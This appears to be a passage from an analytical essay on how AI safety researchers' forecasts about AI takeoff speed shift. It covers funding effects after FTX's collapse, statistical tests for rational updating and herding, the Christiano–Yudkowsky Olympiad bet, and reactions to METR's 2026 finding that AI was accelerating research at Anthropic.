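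The collapse of FTX in November 2022 came close to a natural experiment on whether funding affects researchers' views, because the exchange went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to what researchers thought about AI. Its Future Fund had started making grants only that February, and many grantees had to return money they had received after 11 August. One could compare these grantees with similar researchers who had relied on other funders and see whether their views changed differently afterwards.

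The collapse also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. On the 2022 figures, removing the Future Fund reduces the effective number of funders from 2.1 to 1.3. If researchers adapt their opinions to their likely funders, those who had lost FTX money should have moved towards Open Philanthropy's views. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two events. Comparing researchers who lost FTX money with those who didn't would still work, provided that ChatGPT affected both groups about equally.

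Even so, any effect would probably be small. The Future Fund had existed for less than a year, and other donors replaced some of the lost money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $13 million on AI safety in its first round of 2023, nearly twice what it spent in all of 2022. Much of the shift towards slow takeoff also came before the Future Fund existed, so the experiment could show whether funding affects opinion but not whether funding caused that shift.

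Prizes for changing a funder's mind test whether researchers can also influence funders. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates about AI, but FTX collapsed before the fund could award them. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. The essays are weak evidence of what their writers believed, because the prizes gave people a reason to argue against the funder. The judges' response is more informative. A funder that responds to evidence should sometimes change its published probabilities after reading a good essay, and then change its grants. Awarding a prize is weaker evidence, since judges can admire an essay without being persuaded by it. The contests were about timelines and catastrophic risk, so they are at most indirect evidence about takeoff.

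The wider funder base of 2026 offers a better opportunity because researchers can still collect data as it develops. Manifund expects the year's total to be more than three times the 2025 figure. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, and its 15 evaluators, who recommend grants, include Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, Scott Alexander and Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky complained less than a year earlier about who controlled the money and now helps direct some of it, though the amount is small compared with Coefficient's billion dollars.

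If dependence on Open Philanthropy discouraged people from defending fast takeoff, they should now defend it more openly, especially those who have Lightcone money and no longer need Coefficient's. If the revival of intelligence-explosion views comes from new evidence about AI doing AI research, people who still depend on Coefficient should change their views just as much as those who don't. This comparison will be imperfect because researchers choose where to apply and Moskovitz contributes to both funders. Lightcone Commons plans to close its second round in mid-December 2026, so it could still ask all applicants for their views on takeoff before they learn the results, and again a year later.

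## Forecasts over time and how they were scored

Two answers a year apart show whether someone's view has changed, but not whether the change was reasonable. A longer series of forecasts can help us judge that, because a rational person's probabilities move only in certain ways, whatever the evidence. We can also now compare some AI forecasts with what happened.

### Which changes of mind a rational person can predict

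Someone who knows that next year's evidence will raise their probability of slow takeoff should raise it today. In a 2023 essay about people who become more worried about AI whenever a better model appears, Carlsmith corrects the common misreading that this rule makes the direction of a change unpredictable. The rule requires only that the expected change be zero. A person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. It will probably rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, and the two balance.

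The rule also limits large changes. A rational person should see at most a 1/x chance that their probability will ever grow x-fold. A researcher who gave slow takeoff 30% in 2018 should have seen at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 75%, since 0.30/0.75 = 0.4. A change of that size is therefore unremarkable, and even a whole field could make it rationally, because everyone would be responding to the same evidence.

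Carlsmith applies the rule to people who say they will worry about AI once the experts do. If they think the experts may well start worrying, they should worry somewhat already. The same applies to anyone who expects to follow colleagues toward a view. Suppose a researcher gives slow takeoff a 20% probability, but thinks there is a 60% chance that her leading colleagues will accept it and knows that she would then raise her own probability to 60%. Her probability today should be at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, even if she would lower it to zero if they rejected the view.

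However, Carlsmith broke the rule with no one to imitate, so breaking it does not prove imitation. His report had given a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. This implied a risk of about 8% once such AI existed, but he soon realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he encountered it. He had also expected language models to improve quickly, yet their progress still felt surprising when it came.

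Some people should even expect to become more worried for a while. In an example Carlsmith borrows from Katja Grace, a passenger on a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If no sign appears a mile downstream to rule out the waterfall, the risk rises to 10%, as the passenger expected. Similarly, someone who thinks AI will probably automate AI research, and that a fast takeoff is possible only if it does, should expect to think a fast takeoff slightly more likely as automation approaches.

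### Measuring how much a forecaster moves

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this rule into a test that works without any knowledge of the evidence. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), which is greatest at even odds. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For one step from p to q, the difference between them is

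(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster's q is equal to p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

If someone's probability of slow takeoff goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.4 and then to 0.8, the movement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of 0.09. This person has moved about three times as much as expected from the fall in uncertainty.

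That alone proves nothing, because the two quantities are equal only on average. Someone watching two coin tosses should start with a 25% probability of two heads. If the coins land heads and then tails, the probability rises to 50% and then falls to zero. The movement is 5/16, more than the average of 3/16 over all outcomes, even though the observer has made no mistake. In the working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) calculate how extreme a single path must be to count as evidence of irrationality. For a question that starts at even odds and is eventually resolved, a rational person's total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. They suspect the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which is still far above 0.29.

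Many paths together can be informative, but the working paper's rule of thumb is that their total movement should be at least 3. Eleven paths like the one above would reach that, but they would also have to be independent, and the forecasts of eleven researchers following the same debate about takeoff are not. Tracking each researcher's forecasts on many unrelated questions would be better. When Augenblick and Rabin did this for more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. AI safety researchers' excess movement would have to be above 20% before it looked unusual.

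The test doesn't work on a group's average if the group's membership changes. If 100 researchers all give slow takeoff a 30% probability, and 100 newcomers who give it 70% join them, the average rises to 50% even though nobody has changed their mind. The rise adds 0.04 of movement and increases uncertainty by 0.04, so the group appears to have moved too much.

The test is also poor at detecting a bandwagon. Anyone who copies a rational leader's probabilities will pass, because the leader updates rationally. People can also fail without copying anyone. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Since most evidence about takeoff is weak, people thinking entirely for themselves might still revise their probabilities too much.

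Another problem is that many AI forecasters publish an expected date rather than a probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values, however erratic, can't show that a person was irrational unless we also know how uncertain they were. A forecaster whose date repeatedly shifts by a decade may have been very uncertain all along.

### Whether forecasters lean towards the consensus

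Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a more direct test of herding for the forecasts of financial analysts. An analyst who expects profits of 60 when the consensus is 40 might publish 50 to avoid standing out. The true figure will then exceed the analyst's forecast more than half the time. Analysts who start below the consensus and move up towards it will make the opposite error. The test averages two shares:

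S = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that are too high + share of below-consensus forecasts that are too low)

Unbiased forecasters have an S of about 0.5. If 40% of the forecasts above the consensus prove too high and 44% of those below it prove too low, S is the average, 0.42, which suggests herding. An S above 0.5 suggests that forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

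Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that affect everyone. If AI advances faster than expected, perhaps only 10% of high forecasts will be too high while 90% of low forecasts are too low, and S stays at 0.5. But a very large surprise makes the test useless, because when every forecast is too low, the shares are 0% and 100%, and S is 0.5 whether or not people herded.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts tended to overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found the same tendency in forecasts of housing construction. In Canada and the United States, those forecasts were less accurate when the tendency was stronger. Social distortion can therefore take the form of exaggerated disagreement as well as herding. A well-known AI forecaster may gain more attention from an unusual forecast than from an accurate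 one.

The test needs individual forecasts, the consensus forecasters could see at the time, and the outcomes. Two sets of AI forecasts could supply these if their organisers have kept the records. One is a survey on AI progress in 2025, which the research group Epoch AI helped to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Respondents did worse on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

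The other is LEAP, a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose questions include benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) reviews some of its results. Neither set of forecasts could show directly whether people herded on takeoff, but both could show whether the same forecasters herd on questions with known answers. If they do, herding on takeoff is more likely. Forecasters who give their colleagues' opinions the right amount of weight will pass this test, so it can detect only excessive deference.

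### Before, with or after the evidence

The dates when people changed their minds can rule out some causes. Christiano's essay of February 2018 made a new argument but included little new data. OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020 presented data showing that language models' errors fell smoothly as computing power grew. Anyone who adopted the slow-takeoff view between those dates could have been responding to the essay, or to Christiano's reputation, but not to the published paper. Adamczewski was already describing a change in the field's arguments in 2019, so some of the shift probably happened in this period.

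People who change their forecasts before the evidence arrives aren't necessarily following fashion. Researchers inside a company see results before they publish them, and Carlsmith dates the discovery of scaling laws to "2017, or at least 2020". A good forecaster who expects smooth results will also change their forecast early and then react very little when the results arrive. But someone who had adopted the fashionable view would react very little too. The two would differ only if the results had come in sudden jumps, in which case the good forecaster should have moved back toward their earlier forecast.

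A large change in someone's forecast within weeks of the paper would be better evidence that the data mattered, especially if their colleagues hadn't changed theirs. A change two years later is harder to interpret, because the person may have been waiting for colleagues to change first or may have read the paper late.

The speed of the shift could also help distinguish the explanations. If 10% of the unconvinced read Christiano's essay each month and all of them agree with it, 72% of the field will accept it within a year, and the largest gain will come in the first month. If people convert by copying, the gains start small and grow as there are more people to copy. If the monthly gain is 0.2x(1 − x), for example, where x is the share already convinced, support grows by about one percentage point a month when 5% of the field is convinced and by five points when half of it is.

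A slow start followed by a rapid rise would be only modest evidence of a bandwagon. People often learn of an essay from colleagues who liked it, so a good argument can spread slowly at first even if every reader judges it independently. Newcomers can also produce this pattern if the field's growth accelerates.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for disagreements that events would settle soon and found few. Yudkowsky thought that if Christiano was right, the economy would probably double in four years or less at some point before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end.

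Christiano and Yudkowsky chose to bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They were betting on whether, for any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at it. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

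In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky earned log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit, so an observer who had trusted both forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2:1 on this evidence alone. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

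Even a 2:1 update is probably too large. Christiano thought a much smaller update would be reasonable, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully. A public prediction market on the bet had traded at 40% or more early on, far above both forecasts. Yudkowsky won because his forecast was closer than Christiano's, but others had forecast the result more accurately than either of them.

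The choice of problems also helped AI reach gold in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the contest usually has two hard problems, but that year had only one. Neither system solved it, and the other five were no harder than problems AI had already solved. With a more typical set, AI might well have missed gold.

The bet's most useful feature is that Christiano recorded beforehand how the outcome would change his view of takeoff. A gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a fast one, from about 30% to 50%. By Carlsmith's rule, failure then had to lower it slightly:

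0.08 × 0.50 + 0.92 × p = 0.30, so p ≈ 0.283

His figures also imply that he thought a gold medal 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be hard as if it would not, since a medal would raise his odds of a hard takeoff from 3:7 to 1:1. He gave a school contest so much weight because he thought success would suggest that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on the smooth scaling of machine learning.

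But he also wrote that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. This second judgement seems more persuasive, since we would expect a jump in a neglected field given his argument about well-funded competition. The medal is therefore better evidence that AI was progressing quickly than that takeoff will be fast.

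### Todd's review of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd's review covers the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

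The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher score than most forecasters expected, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

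He attributes his errors partly to a change in trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, but it made him wrong on many questions because they all depended on whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who miss in the same direction may have made the same reasonable guess, so their shared error is little evidence that they copied one another.

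Todd's conclusion depends somewhat on the period and the questions. Forecasters did much better in Epoch AI's results for 2025, and on one test of programming ability they were too optimistic, predicting a best score of 88% when the actual best was 81%. The people most confident of rapid progress also expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which described AI automating AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, they found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

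Most of these forecasts concern how fast AI is improving, which could be very fast before either kind of takeoff:

| Forecast | Result | Relevance to takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025: Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky 16% | Gold in July 2025 | Slight |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026: Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Hardly any |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026: superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Some, since weaker AI should earn a great deal in a slow takeoff |
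| No large effect on output or employment yet: most forecasters | Correct | Some, and more the longer it remains true |
| AI progress at three times its earlier rate before 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | Not yet known | Direct |

The revenue figure is only slight evidence for slow takeoff, because a hundred billion dollars is about 0.1% of world output, far too little to affect Christiano's test. The lack of an effect on output could matter more. If AI keeps improving this quickly while the economy grows at its usual rate, takeoff may well count as fast by that test, as Yudkowsky predicted.

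The forecasts of a threefold acceleration, from the pilot study that METR ran in 2025, bear directly on whether to expect an intelligence explosion.

### The return of the intelligence explosion

By 2026 the idea of an intelligence explosion was again common in AI safety. An introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptical essay from September, describes belief in a "fast takeoff" as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety people. The best evidence for an acceleration came soon afterwards from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR studied the company's records and interviewed about 15 employees.

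Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

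The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Most of the tasks also had clear answers, unlike choosing a promising research direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, likewise measures a speed-up from coding agents and notes that their performance remains uneven.

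Forecasters reacted within days. On 6 November, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Three days later, Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's findings had led many people to expect advanced AI sooner.

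In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the acceleration very unexpected and changed their forecasts. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

Lifland and colleagues' revision is one of the clearest examples in the takeoff debate of forecasters responding to evidence. They named the finding that changed their minds and published their forecasts from before and after it. They had also revised in the other direction when the evidence was disappointing. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had reported that AI was speeding up research less than their scenario predicted, partly because they had lowered their estimate of its effect in early 2025.

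But the three prompt reactions were all to one report, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Cotra works at METR, though not on this project, and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. The forecasts in the November update also seem to have converged. Early in the year, Kokotajlo had expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s. Lifland seems to have moved further to reach the same year, though the comparison is rough because automating coding is a different milestone from replacing researchers. The evidence may have been strong enough to outweigh their differences, or co-authors may have influenced one another.

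The revival also began before METR's measurements. Four of the five safety experts who discussed the question in interviews in 2023 and 2024 already thought a hard takeoff was likely. They may have correctly anticipated what AI would do for research. Some of the renewed interest may also have come from how vivid the new models were, since Carlsmith noticed that ChatGPT and its successors changed his gut feelings even though he had expected such progress.

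Current expectations differ from the 2008 scenario. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected about one year between the automation of coding and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two, whereas Yudkowsky had once considered a few hours possible. AI is already speeding up research while companies still employ human researchers, which fits the gradual view better than the idea of one program suddenly rewriting itself. Much of the apparent return to fast takeoff is therefore compatible with what many people meant by slow takeoff. But a takeoff completed by about 2028 would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's test, because output would not have time to double over four years first.

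### A response to evidence or a collapsing cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that one modest finding can overturn it, so a sudden change in opinion after a report like METR's could reflect either evidence or fashion. The size of each person's change is more informative. People who agree on the strength of a new finding should multiply their odds by the same number. If the finding is three times as likely under fast takeoff, someone at 20% should go to 43%, someone at 50% to 75%, and someone at 80% to 92%. All three now consider fast takeoff more likely, but they still disagree.

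When a cascade collapses, people who had been setting aside their own evidence begin to use it again. Many of them should therefore cite reasons they had held for years, and some should move much further than the new finding justifies. Their opinions should also diverge before any new cascade forms. If everyone instead settles on the same number at once, they have probably started to follow someone else.

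It would also help to know who had read the report. Researchers who studied its uncertainties should have changed their forecasts less if they thought the true figure was nearer 1.1 than 2.9. Those who had only heard that AI was doubling the pace of research would have had no reason to make that adjustment.

Later corrections offer another test. If METR or another group finds that the true speed-up was only 1.1, people who responded to the original estimate should return most of the way to their earlier forecasts, while people who changed their forecasts because their colleagues did will probably wait for those colleagues to change back.

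METR's pilot study recorded in advance how forecasters would respond to one such finding. Told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median probability of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%. The experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%. If AI reaches that standard and the experts' probability then jumps to 60%, the finding alone would not explain the jump, and one would have to ask them what else they had learned and whom they had been listening to.
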